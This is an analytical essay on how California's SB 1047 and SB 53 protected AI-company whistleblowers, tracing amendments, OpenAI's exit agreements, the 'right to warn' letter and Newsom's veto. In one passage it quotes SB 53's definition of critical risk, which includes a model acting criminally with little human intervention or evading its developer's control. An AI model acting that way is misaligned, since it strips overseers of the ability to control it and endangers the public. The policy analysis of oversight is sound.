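Saunders then said it was "very unclear" to employees which parts of government had expertise in which problems. He said they wanted to reach someone who understood the issue and had some ability to act on it. They also needed, he said, protection that covered suspected harms or risks to society, not only suspected violations of law.

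Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, said she had to teach herself when a disclosure would count as whistleblowing and when it would break her non-disclosure agreement. She wanted an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question before taking any risk. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that an employee worried about a new kind of AI risk might have to gamble on whether it was enough of a financial matter for the SEC's protections to apply. In her view, the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules".

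### Three separate problems

Silencing contracts are the easiest problem in this testimony to fix, because a company can delete the terms, as OpenAI largely did in May, and a legislature can ban them without deciding how dangerous AI is. An effective ban has to cover former employees and indirect penalties such as exclusion from share sales.

Better contracts would not help the engineer if she still worked at the company, because it could legally fire her for reporting a danger that broke no law. Legislators can make the dangerous conduct illegal, as SB 1047's safety duties would have done, or protect reports of serious risk directly, as Saunders proposed and the California Assembly had already done in its version of SB 1047. Direct protection also covers risks that nobody foresaw when they wrote the safety duties, but courts have to judge whether an employee's fear was reasonable in a field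 where experts disagree.

Even if the engineer were free to speak and fully protected, she would still need someone she could trust to receive her report. California's hotline could only refer her elsewhere, the SEC dealt with securities, and an internal channel would take her back to the company she was worried about. SB 1047 named the Attorney General, who could act on a report but would have depended on the proposed Frontier Model Division for technical advice. If that office could not hire people able to assess a pathogen test, the officials with the power to stop the release would have no good way to tell whether they should.

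## How the Assembly rewrote SB 1047's clause, June to August 2024

When SB 1047 reached the California Assembly, its whistleblower clause protected only people who told the Attorney General that a developer was violating the bill's safety duties. By the end of August, the Assembly had extended the clause to people who reported a dangerous model even if the developer had broken no law. It also let people report to the state Labor Commissioner and protected the staff of outside contractors. However, it removed the risk of a multimillion-dollar penalty for retaliation.

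The table lists the Assembly's versions, with LegiScan's dates, alongside the events at OpenAI. The enrolled version is the final text the Legislature sends to the governor.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Whistleblower clause |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Senate amends the bill | Contractors, unpaid advisers and an anonymous internal channel already included |
| 17 May | Vox reports on OpenAI's exit agreements | No change |
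| 4 June | Current and former AI company staff publish the "right to warn" letter | No change |
| 5 June | First Assembly version | Same wording as in April |
| 20 June | Version after the Privacy Committee's hearing | Probably no change of substance |
| 3 July | Version after the Judiciary Committee's vote | Labor Commissioner and reports of lawful dangers included |
| 13 July | The Washington Post reports the complaint to the SEC | No change |
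| 19 August | Version after the Appropriations Committee's vote | Probably the final wording |
| 22 August | Last amended version | Final wording |
| 3 September | Enrolled version | Final wording |

### A promise in June

The Assembly's first version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), appeared the day after the "right to warn" letter. Its whistleblower clause is identical to the one in the 16 April text, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024). The bill therefore included contractors, unpaid advisers and the internal channel a month before anyone outside OpenAI was discussing the company's exit agreements.

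The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, heard the bill on 18 June. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with three paragraphs from the "right to warn" letter about the risks of AI and companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. The staff then noted the letter's complaint that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know, and wrote that the bill sought to strengthen those obligations.

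The committee's June amendments mostly concerned parts of the bill other than the whistleblower clause. They removed the exemption for developers who certified in advance that a model would be harmless, required outside audits from 2028, and created a Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Frontier Model Division. The analysis reprints the amended bill but omits the whistleblower section, so the 20 June version probably didn't change it. The amendments also replaced "hazardous capabilities" with "critical harm" throughout the bill, which would have required a matching edit to the clause's definition of a contractor.

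On whistleblowers, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded only Wiener's promise to keep working on "expanding whistleblower protections in collaboration with the Assembly Judiciary Committee". The committee's analysis did not give a reason for the expansion or say what it should contain, and it did not mention OpenAI's exit agreements. Wiener had also agreed to keep working on several other parts of the bill, including a new enforcement scheme to be written with the Judiciary Committee.

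The Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), and a new version followed the next day. The Markup's news story *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported on 12 August that employees would be able to go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about any AI model capable of causing critical harm. The 3 July version was still the latest then, so it must have contained both changes.

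The Assembly made the other changes to the clause between late June and 22 August. July is the most likely month for most of them, because Wiener was due to rework the whistleblower protections and the penalties with the Judiciary Committee that month.

### Reports of a lawful danger

The most important change was to what employees could report. The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still let an employee report a breach of the safety duties. It also let her report an AI model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, or of materially helping someone to cause it, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". In both cases she needed reasonable cause to believe what she reported.

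The engineer with the pathogen warning lacked this protection under section 1102.5. If she worked for a developer of a covered model, she could now tell the Attorney General that the model would help an untrained user make a dangerous pathogen, without having to name a statute that the company had violated.

The new wording added little for a covered model about to be released, because the bill already prohibited a release that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But that prohibition did not apply while a developer was only training or evaluating a model, so an employee who found something alarming during a test, months before any release, might have had no violation to report.

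The new wording also helped employees who could see a danger but could not tell whether the company was complying with the bill. The June text required safety protocols that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. The enrolled bill instead required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that depends on what comparable companies do and how well the developer documented its work. A researcher who runs one set of tests may know very well what they found but would struggle to judge whether the company had met that standard.

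Smaller models raised a different problem. The clause expressly included reports about a model "that is not a covered model", which would have been valuable because a company with one enormous model usually has many smaller ones. But the bill defined critical harm as harm caused or materially enabled by a covered model or a copy or modification of one. Read literally, that definition meant a smaller model could never pose a risk of critical harm, so the words about non-covered models would have had no effect. A judge would probably have avoided that reading, because courts try not to interpret a statute in a way that makes part of it pointless. However, the official summary at the top of the bill mentioned only the risk from "the covered model", which could have made it harder to argue that the clause included smaller ones.

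The definition of critical harm also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In the engineer's case, the company could have argued that each step the model explained was already in a textbook. She would have replied that patiently coaching someone through the steps is different from giving them a textbook. She needed only reasonable cause to believe that she was right.

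The clause also bound only developers of covered models and their contractors, so it did not protect employees of a company that had never trained a covered model, however dangerous the company's models were.

### Contractors and their staff

The enrolled bill still covered the individual contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers listed in the April text. It added subcontractors, and described the contractors' and advisers' work as dealing with "the risk of critical harm" instead of hazardous capabilities.

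The Assembly extended the ban on silencing and retaliation to contractors as employers, so that it covered "a developer of a covered model or a contractor or subcontractor of the developer". This matters because AI companies often hire a firm, rather than a person, to test a model. Suppose a developer pays a small evaluation company to red-team its model, and one of the testers reports the results to the Attorney General. The developer cannot dismiss the tester, because it does not employ him, but it can complain to the evaluation company, which may depend on the developer for most of its income. The evaluation company could have fired him without violating the clause under the April text, but not under the enrolled bill.

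The bill defined "contractor or subcontractor" by reference to section 1777.1 of the Labor Code, which concerns public construction projects. A court might have had some trouble applying a definition written for building firms to an individual academic who advised an AI lab.

### The Labor Commissioner

California's Labor Commissioner enforces the state's employment laws and takes complaints of retaliation. An employee could now bring her warning to the Commissioner instead of the Attorney General, and either official could publish it or pass it to the governor.

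The Labor Commissioner was a reasonable choice for a worker who feared for her job, since that office already dealt with such cases. But it was a strange choice for a warning about a pathogen, because the bill gave the office no staff who could assess the warning and no power to stop a model's release.

The Attorney General had that power, because he could ask a court for an injunction. But by 22 August the bill no longer contained the Frontier Model Division, which would have advised him on possible violations. The Assembly had made it safer to send the state a technical warning, but had removed the office best placed to understand one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked for the division's removal, and Wiener had said he was open to the idea, The Markup reported. The Board of Frontier Models survived, with seats for experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, but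 its main task was to approve regulations.

The final text required the officials to remove confidential information from a complaint before releasing it, along with anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety, such as the steps for making the pathogen. It did not specifically require them to remove details that would identify the employee.

### Contracts

The Senate's clause already forbade a developer from preventing a disclosure to the Attorney General. The Assembly specified that this included preventing it "through terms and conditions of employment" or by "seeking to enforce" such terms. Under the enforcement wording, a developer might have violated the clause if its lawyers wrote to remind an employee of her confidentiality agreement after she had contacted the Attorney General.

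It is less clear how the clause would have applied to an exit agreement like OpenAI's. Its definition of "employee" did not mention former employees, and an agreement signed on departure is not obviously a term of employment. A former employee could have argued that the clause covered her because she still worked there when she learned of the danger and signed the agreement. The clause also preserved existing protections in the Government Code, including those of the Silenced No More Act, but they did not clearly cover a warning about a danger that broke no law.

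Even on a generous reading, the clause protected only reports to two state officials. The enrolled bill would have left in place agreements like OpenAI's not to speak publicly, and it did not regulate whether companies could exclude people from share sales.

### The internal channel

The Assembly kept the April text's anonymous internal channel and widened the list of problems staff could report through it. The enrolled bill added violations of "any other law" and failures to disclose known risks to employees. It also opened the channel to employees of contractors and subcontractors who worked on covered models.

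Smaller changes made the channel more practical. The developer had to keep reports and responses for seven years. The final text also replaced the undefined term "nonconflicted" with a rule that officers and directors had to see the reports and responses unless the report concerned their own "acts or omissions". If a report alleged misconduct by a contractor, the developer had to keep the contractor's uninvolved officers informed too.

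The bill still did not directly forbid retaliation for using the channel. It required developers to give contractors' employees the same anonymity and protection from retaliation as their own employees, which partly closed the gap the April text had left for contractors. The developer's own employees still depended on section 1102.5, which requires a suspected violation of law.

The final text gave someone like the engineer a reason to go straight to the state, as the April text had done for contractors. Suppose the dangerous model was still in testing, so the company had not yet broken any law. The clause protected her if she told the Attorney General. But if she first used the internal channel and her manager worked out who she was, the company could argue that no law barred it from firing her.

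Developers also had to tell staff about these rights. They could either post a notice in every workplace and give equivalent notices to new and remote employees, or send a written notice that every employee acknowledged once a year.

### A smaller penalty

The Assembly expanded the clause in almost every respect but reduced the penalty for breaking it. Under the Senate's version, retaliation arguably exposed a company to the same fine as an unsafe model, up to 10 percent of the cost of developing it. The enrolled bill limited the fine of up to 10 percent, now calculated on the cost of computing power, to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. For retaliation, the Attorney General could seek only the penalty in section 1102.5, at most $10,000 per violation.

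The $10,000 penalty did not cover everyone. It applied only to a breach of the clause "that would constitute a violation of the Labor Code". Firing an employee for reporting a danger that breaks no law does not violate section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, and neither does ending a genuine contractor's work because of a report. On a plain reading, the bill therefore set no fixed penalty for retaliation against the people whom that statute left out.

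An employee harmed by a violation could still ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. The Attorney General could sue for damages, including punitive damages, and for a permanent injunction. But those remedies depended on the Attorney General choosing to sue, and the bill did not expressly give the employee her own claim for damages. For a researcher with valuable equity, an order that restored her job for a few months might not have been enough.

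The record does not show who asked for the lower penalty. The trade associations had complained in June about the bill's "harsh penalties", without mentioning retaliation. Wiener had agreed to restructure enforcement in general, and the lower penalty may have been a by-product.

### Did the OpenAI episode shape the clause?

The best evidence that it did comes from Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that recorded Wiener's promise and so was in a position to know why the clause grew. She told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because people in the industry said they felt muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. She also wrote in a statement that protection "should not be limited to the known risks of advanced AI", since these systems might cause harms that nobody could yet predict.

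She gave this account in August, when linking the bill to OpenAI's critics was good publicity, and the story does not quote her naming OpenAI. But the OpenAI agreements were by far the best-known example of what she described, and her committee's staff had put the "right to warn" letter at the top of their analysis two weeks after it appeared. The episode probably played some part.

The wording also suggests that the letter influenced the clause. The letter had objected that whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", and within a month the clause covered dangers that were not illegal. The gap predated the letter, and a careful lawyer could have noticed it independently, but the Senate's staff had not raised it in the spring.

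There is no such evidence for other changes. The Labor Commissioner already handled retaliation complaints, so the Assembly could have turned to that office without the OpenAI episode. Wiener's statement in the June analysis mentions neither whistleblowers nor OpenAI, and his remarks in The Markup's story are about federal inaction and profit pressure on companies. The SEC complaint became public ten days after the 3 July version, too late to explain it.

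The Assembly took up the letter's complaint about illegality and, in the wording on employment terms, part of its complaint about contracts. It did not adopt the letter's requests on public criticism, an independent channel or former employees.

### What companies and employees said about it

Industry opposition to the bill had grown. The June analysis lists 19 organisations against it, up from nine in April, and two more that would oppose it unless it was amended. They ranged from the California Chamber of Commerce to an association of traffic barricade suppliers. The staff quoted arguments about vague requirements, liability, open-source models and the position of start-ups, but none about whistleblowers.

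Meta, Microsoft and Google also barely mentioned the clause in their long letters to legislators about SB 1047, according to The Markup. Google declined to comment on it. Their near-silence is weak evidence that they accepted the clause, because few companies would have wanted to campaign against whistleblowers in the same summer as the OpenAI revelations. It does suggest that the clause was not the part of the bill they most wanted to remove.

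OpenAI opposed the bill as a whole. When asked about whistleblowers, its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said company policy already protected employees' right to raise issues, including with any government agency. Such a policy is easier to change than a law. Bourgeois did not take a position on the clause.

Anthropic first said it would support SB 1047 if legislators made several changes, and later judged the amended bill likely to do more good than harm. The Markup highlighted Anthropic's request to remove the Frontier Model Division and did not report any objection from the company to the whistleblower clause.

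Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, cited the whistleblower protections as one reason he supported the bill. He argued that if the bill had been in force in 2022, it would either have prevented Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India or led an employee to report the test promptly.

That claim is doubtful for GPT-4. The model was probably well below the computing threshold for a covered model, so the bill would not have bound OpenAI at the time unless the company had also trained a larger one. An employee would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that GPT-4 posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it "possible, but unlikely" that the model could cause a critical harm. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger for the larger models that companies were then preparing to train, because an employee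 could have reported skipping a required safety review as a violation.

On 22 August, the date of the last amended version, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) urged Newsom and the leaders of both houses to support the bill. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that if a developer did something seriously unsafe, "the employees at the lab will be the first to know". They cited OpenAI's exit agreements as an example of what had happened without whistleblower protections, and alleged that the company had fired a colleague partly for raising concerns about security.

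In August they praised SB 1047 for striking a "careful balance" by protecting only disclosures to government officials. This was less than they had asked for in June, when both signed the "right to warn" letter, which also sought protection for staff who went public. The concession was sensible, because companies object much more to having their trade secrets published in a newspaper than to having them in the Attorney General's files, and legislators were unlikely to pass anything broader.

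On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047, according to the National Law Review. They cited the severe risks of the most powerful models and backed the whole bill rather than the whistleblower clause in particular.

### The final votes

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 on 15 August, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047*. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described the accompanying changes as significant. They appear in the 19 August version. The Assembly amended the bill once more on 22 August but did not change the whistleblower clause again. The visible edits in the 22 August text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), are in other sections,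 such as the one on the membership of the Board of Frontier Models.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the California Legislature's roll call lists Bauer-Kahan among those in favour. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to the Legislature's totals. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May. Newsom received it on 9 September and had until the end of the month to sign or veto it.

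## The veto, and SB 53's start as a whistleblower and public-computing bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, including its whistleblower clause, on 29 September 2024. Nothing in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) suggests that he objected to the clause. He did not mention whistleblowers, retaliation or confidentiality agreements, or CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill also proposed. Five months later, Wiener put the whistleblower clause and CalCompute into a new bill, SB 53, and left out the safety duties that Newsom had criticised.

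### The governor's reasons

Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. SB 1047 set its threshold by the cost of training a model and the number of computations used. Newsom thought that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest ones could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill was too strict on large models, because it would have held them to the same standards whether they were doing something trivial, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

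Newsom wanted any future law to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how their abilities are changing. He still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

These arguments concern safety standards for models, which a ban on retaliation does not set. Newsom's worry about small models was, if anything, a reason to widen the whistleblower clause, which did not protect employees of companies that had never trained a covered model.

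His silence is still only weak evidence that he approved of the clause. A California governor can strike out individual spending items but must otherwise sign or veto a bill as a whole, so Newsom did not need an opinion on every part of SB 1047. But Wiener later called this the longest veto message he had ever seen, and Newsom did not criticise the clause anywhere in it.

The business lobby made a similar complaint. CalChamber (2024) said the vetoed bill attempted to put "unworkable restrictions" on AI development, a phrase that fits the bill's rules on testing and release much better than its whistleblower clause.

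### From one sentence to two proposals

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. That version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), had a single operative sentence, which stated that the Legislature intended to pass a law establishing safeguards for frontier models and building the state's capacity to use AI. The law might draw on the findings of a working group of experts that Newsom had set up. The text did not include a whistleblower clause or mention CalCompute.

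Legislators call this an intent bill. It imposes no duties, but it lets its author start the legislative process and fill in the details later. SB 294, the 2023 outline of SB 1047, was also an intent bill.

Wiener added the details on 27 February, replacing the sentence with a whistleblower clause and a plan for CalCompute. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and proposals, preserves the text as *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025). The whistleblower clause is identical in the version of 27 March, which changed only the arrangements for CalCompute.

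Wiener explained in October 2025 on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that he had kept the two "least controversial" pieces of SB 1047 and planned to consider adding others once the working group had reported. He called the fight over SB 1047 "exceptionally painful" and said it had cost him supporters. He said the earlier bill would have exposed companies to liability if they failed to test their models and something went wrong, and that this liability approach "didn't fly".

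The trade associations' recorded objections in 2024 support his account, since they were to other parts of the bill. Wiener probably also had a tactical reason. With a bill already moving through the Senate, he would have something to amend when the experts' report arrived, and until then opponents would have little to attack.

When one of the podcast's hosts suggested moving on to other parts of the law, Wiener returned to the whistleblower clause. He said it "actually is quite important" because it protected people who reported something dangerous that broke no law.

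### CalCompute

CalCompute was meant to give people outside the big companies access to the computing power that large AI models require. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener's announcement of SB 1047, had listed start-ups, researchers and community groups as its users. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted a Washington Post report that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 specialised chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. SB 53 would have produced only a plan for the cluster. A consortium of 14 unpaid members would tell the Legislature by 1 January 2027 what CalCompute would cost, how to fund and govern it, and who should be able to use it, and would then dissolve. The University of California would host the cluster if possible. The consortium's work would start only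 if the Legislature provided money. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53, called CalCompute a "public option" for cloud computing in *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025). Keeping CalCompute in the new bill helped Wiener keep the group as an ally.

### The clause of 27 March 2025

SB 53 changed the purpose of whistleblowing. Under SB 1047, employees would have helped the state enforce a set of safety rules. The March version of SB 53 contained no such rules, so employees' warnings would have had to take their place. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with that version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

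| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, 27 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies bound | Developers of covered models, their contractors and subcontractors | Developers that had trained a foundation model using at least $100 million of computing power |
| What staff could report | A breach of the safety duties, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A critical risk, or false or misleading statements about managing it |
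| Who could receive the report | Attorney General, Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities, colleagues with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem |
| Publication by officials | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| What the employee could seek in court | A temporary or preliminary injunction | Temporary, preliminary or permanent injunctions, and attorney's fees |
| Fixed penalty for retaliation | Up to $10,000 per violation, in some cases | None |

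**Companies.** A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that learns from a broad range of data, largely without human labels. The $100 million threshold was based on the prevailing price of renting computing power. Newsom had criticised this kind of cost threshold, and it made an employee's protection depend on a figure her employer might never have told her.

But once a company had passed the threshold, the clause applied to all its foundation models, including cheap ones. This fixed SB 1047's confused treatment of smaller models. SB 53 still excluded specialised systems, such as a model that only designs proteins, because a foundation model had to be useful "across a wide range of contexts", so the bill addressed only half of Newsom's concern about smaller, specialised models.

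**Critical risk.** The bill defined a critical risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about in one of four ways:

- someone creates and releases a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack;
- a model, with little human intervention, does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it, meaning one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
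- a model evades the control of its developer or user.

The numbers made the definition more precise than SB 1047's "mass casualties", and the damage threshold doubled from $500 million to $1 billion. But employees no longer had to show that a risk was "unreasonable", a word that would have let a company argue that a model's benefits outweighed its dangers. Wiener also helped them by dropping the exclusion for harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

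Suppose the engineer with the pathogen warning works for a company above the threshold. She needs reasonable cause to believe there is a material risk that someone will use the model to make and release the pathogen, killing or seriously hurting more than 100 people. The company can still argue that the model adds nothing to an existing danger, but it can no longer defeat her claim just by producing a textbook with the same steps. The clause does not protect her if she expects the pathogen to harm about 40 people.

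SB 1047 would have let employees report false statements about a company's safety protocol through the internal channel. SB 53 let them report false or misleading statements about critical risk to the authorities, even if the statements broke no other law. This was valuable because the bill imposed no safety duties, so a company's own promises were often the only standard available.

Suppose a company announces that it tests whether each of its models can help with biological weapons, and then skips the test. Under SB 1047, an employee could have reported the company for breaking its own safety protocol, which the bill would have required it to follow. Under SB 53, she could report that the announcement was false. If the company had never promised to test, she could report the skipped test only if it created a critical risk.

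SB 53 also protected employees who reported to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. This removed SB 1047's incentive to bypass the company when reporting a danger that broke no law. SB 53 did not mention supervisors who lacked that authority, although section 1102.5 protects reports of suspected violations to anyone with authority over the employee.

The bill also added federal authorities, who might be the obvious people to tell about a planned cyberattack or a weapons risk. It dropped the Labor Commissioner and let employees use the Attorney General's existing hotline.

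The weakness of SB 53 was that it did not let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a dangerous release, as SB 1047 would have. If the engineer reported a model that broke no law, the Attorney General could pass the warning on but might have had no legal basis for acting on it himself.

SB 53 kept the anonymous internal reporting channel, including the monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and good-faith standard.

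The ban on retaliation still protected only employees who had reasonable cause for their reports, so an honest employee with a poorly supported suspicion could lose her job if the company identified her. The reporting process was also narrower than SB 1047's. The bill no longer required companies to accept anonymous reports of false statements, to keep records for seven years or to open the channel to contractors' employees.

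SB 53 used the same burden of proof as section 1102.5, which favours an employee once she has linked the company's action to her report. Including this rule in the new clause extended it to reports of dangers that broke no law.

An employee could ask for a temporary injunction while her case was pending. The judge had to grant appropriate relief if there was reasonable cause to believe the company had violated the clause, and had to consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal would not suspend the order. The company could still discipline or dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

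Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 was clearly written to let employees bring their own lawsuits, because it allowed courts to award attorney's fees to a successful plaintiff. But it had no provision on damages, so a company's financial exposure was uncertain, and the deterrent might have been weak for a firm that could easily pay a former employee's lawyers.

### Who counted as an employee

The definition of "employee" was the least finished part of the clause. It covered corporate officers and ordinary employees in any job, so a salesperson who learned of a dangerous test result had the same rights as a safety researcher. The difficulty was with contractors and unpaid advisers.

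The bill covered them if they were involved with "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm from covered models". "Critical harm" and "covered models" were SB 1047's terms. SB 53 dealt with critical risk and foundation models, and it did not define either of the older terms. Wiener's staff had apparently copied the passage from the vetoed bill without updating it. A judge might have treated this as an obvious slip and substituted the new terms, but a developer could reasonably have argued that the old ones had no settled meaning.

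The definition of a contractor was even stranger. It listed firms, corporations, partnerships and associations, along with their responsible managing officers, but not individual freelancers. It also included managers whom the Labor Commissioner had found personally responsible for a wilful violation "of this chapter". SB 1047 had borrowed the definition from a public construction statute, which uses it to identify businesses and managers to be punished. In SB 1047's whistleblower clause, the same words appeared to protect managers who had violated the clause.

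Read literally, the text might therefore have protected a testing company but not a freelance red-teamer working alone. A court would probably have tried to avoid that result, since the passage was obviously meant to protect outside experts.

SB 53 also dropped the ban on retaliation by contractors against their own staff, which reopened a gap the Assembly had closed in SB 1047 the previous summer.

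The San Francisco Public Press later wrote in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify under the early drafts. This fairly describes what supporters wanted, but it overstates the coverage of the March text, which covered contractors only if they did risk-related work and did not mention board members or former employees.

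### The sponsors' case and the events of 2024

Encode (a youth-led advocacy group), Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The Senate Judiciary staff quoted at length from a letter by a coalition that included all three.

The coalition first argued that AI companies' non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements were often so broad that they limited "nearly all disclosures that are not explicitly protected by law". Employees might therefore not report a sincere safety concern to the government even when reporting it was their best or only option.

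The coalition then argued that in older industries a serious safety hazard probably violates some regulation, so a worker who reports it is already protected, whereas dangerous behaviour at an AI company might be legal. It said SB 53 would extend "essentially the same protections" to reports of catastrophic risk and false safety claims.

These arguments support each other. If a contract forbids every disclosure that the law does not expressly protect, then protecting reports of lawful dangers also limits what the contract can forbid. The coalition also wanted employees to have an internal way to report, so that companies could fix problems before the government became involved. It said that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had such processes, and that the bill would turn an emerging industry norm into law.

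The bill's wording fit the complaint about contracts less well. It barred a developer from making or enforcing a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented disclosure, but did not mention contracts. SB 1047 had expressly included terms of employment and attempts to enforce them. A judge would probably have treated an agreement as a policy if the company required every employee to sign it, but an agreement negotiated with one departing researcher would have been harder to bring under the clause.

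The OpenAI episode influenced SB 53 mostly indirectly. The Judiciary staff did not discuss OpenAI's exit agreements or the "right to warn" letter, and the coalition passages they quoted mentioned OpenAI only as a company that already had an internal process. But the coalition's case closely resembled the one former OpenAI employees had made in 2024. It repeated a phrase from Saunders and Kokotajlo's August letter, that insiders would be "the first to know" of a danger.

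The stronger connection is in the text. Within weeks of the "right to warn" letter, the Assembly had extended SB 1047's clause to cover dangers that broke no law, and Wiener carried that extension into SB 53. He did not add the other protections that the episode had shown to be missing. The March bill did not expressly protect vested equity, the right to sell shares, or anyone who took a warning to the public.

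The Judiciary staff made their own case for the clause, at much greater length than they had for the one in SB 1047. They argued that most public bodies lacked the expertise to evaluate foundation models without information from insiders, and that whistleblowers were often "the last line of defense" when companies put profit or competition first.

### An easy passage through the Senate

SB 53 met almost no resistance in the Senate. Its first committee, Governmental Organization, approved it 13 to 0 on 25 March, when Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described it as a "slimmed down version" of the vetoed bill. The Judiciary Committee's analysis for 8 April lists 16 organisations in support, including the sponsors, and none in opposition. Nine organisations had opposed SB 1047 at the same stage.

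No leading AI developer was among the supporters either, and the lack of recorded opposition does not prove that the industry accepted the clause, because the committee could record only the letters that reached it in time. The San Francisco Public Press later obtained correspondence in which opponents strongly objected to the whistleblower protections in early drafts, although its article does not date those letters. Companies may also not have thought a small bill about whistleblowers and a computing study worth fighting in April.

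CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), a hearing transcript, shows the chair, Thomas Umberg, listing SB 53 on the consent calendar, which committees use to approve uncontroversial bills together, normally without debate. The committee passed the bill 13 to 0 with the leftover terms still in the definition of "employee", although its job included checking such wording.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the remaining votes. The Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file on 21 April and voted 6 to 0 on 23 May to release it with amendments. The full Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, with three senators not voting. SB 1047 had passed the Senate 32 to 1 a year earlier.

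The bill was still mainly about whistleblowers at that point. Miller (2025), in *California Senate advances bill protecting AI whistleblowers*, wrote that it aimed to protect people who believed their employers were creating AI systems that posed a "critical risk". By the Assembly's first committee vote on 1 July, Newsom's experts had published their report and Wiener could begin adding to the bill.

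## The governor's expert report and the wider clause of summer 2025

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, published its final report on 17 June 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener used the report to turn SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest AI developers. Many of the new duties followed the report's advice, but Wiener had published the whistleblower clause before the group released even a draft.

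### The Working Group

The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Newsom asked them to help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on scientific analysis of what frontier models can do and how their abilities are changing.

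The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments. It received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The draft's expert reviewers included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the "right to warn" letter.

In the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", without arguing for or against any particular bill. They reasoned that developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should get them to publish what they know and make sure outsiders can check it.

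### Whistleblowers in the final report

One of the eight principles describes whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The report devotes about a page to whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues first observed that most of what outsiders know about AI developers is what the developers have deliberately disclosed. Developers often disclosed very little. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness about how they reduced risks was 31 percent. Employees or other insiders may disclose more in exceptional cases, and the report cites the "right to warn" letter as an example of insiders asking for the freedom to do so.

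The governor's expert report endorsed whistleblower protection in general but left most of the details open. It said "a central question" was whether the law should protect contractors and other third parties as well as employees. According to the report, wider coverage might make companies more accountable but would also cost more, because developers might need additional reporting channels and legal frameworks. The report did not say whether the benefit was worth the cost. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) also described this passage as noting trade-offs.

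The cost they mentioned comes mainly from running an internal reporting process. A legislature could avoid much of it by forbidding retaliation against contractors without requiring companies to let contractors use that process.

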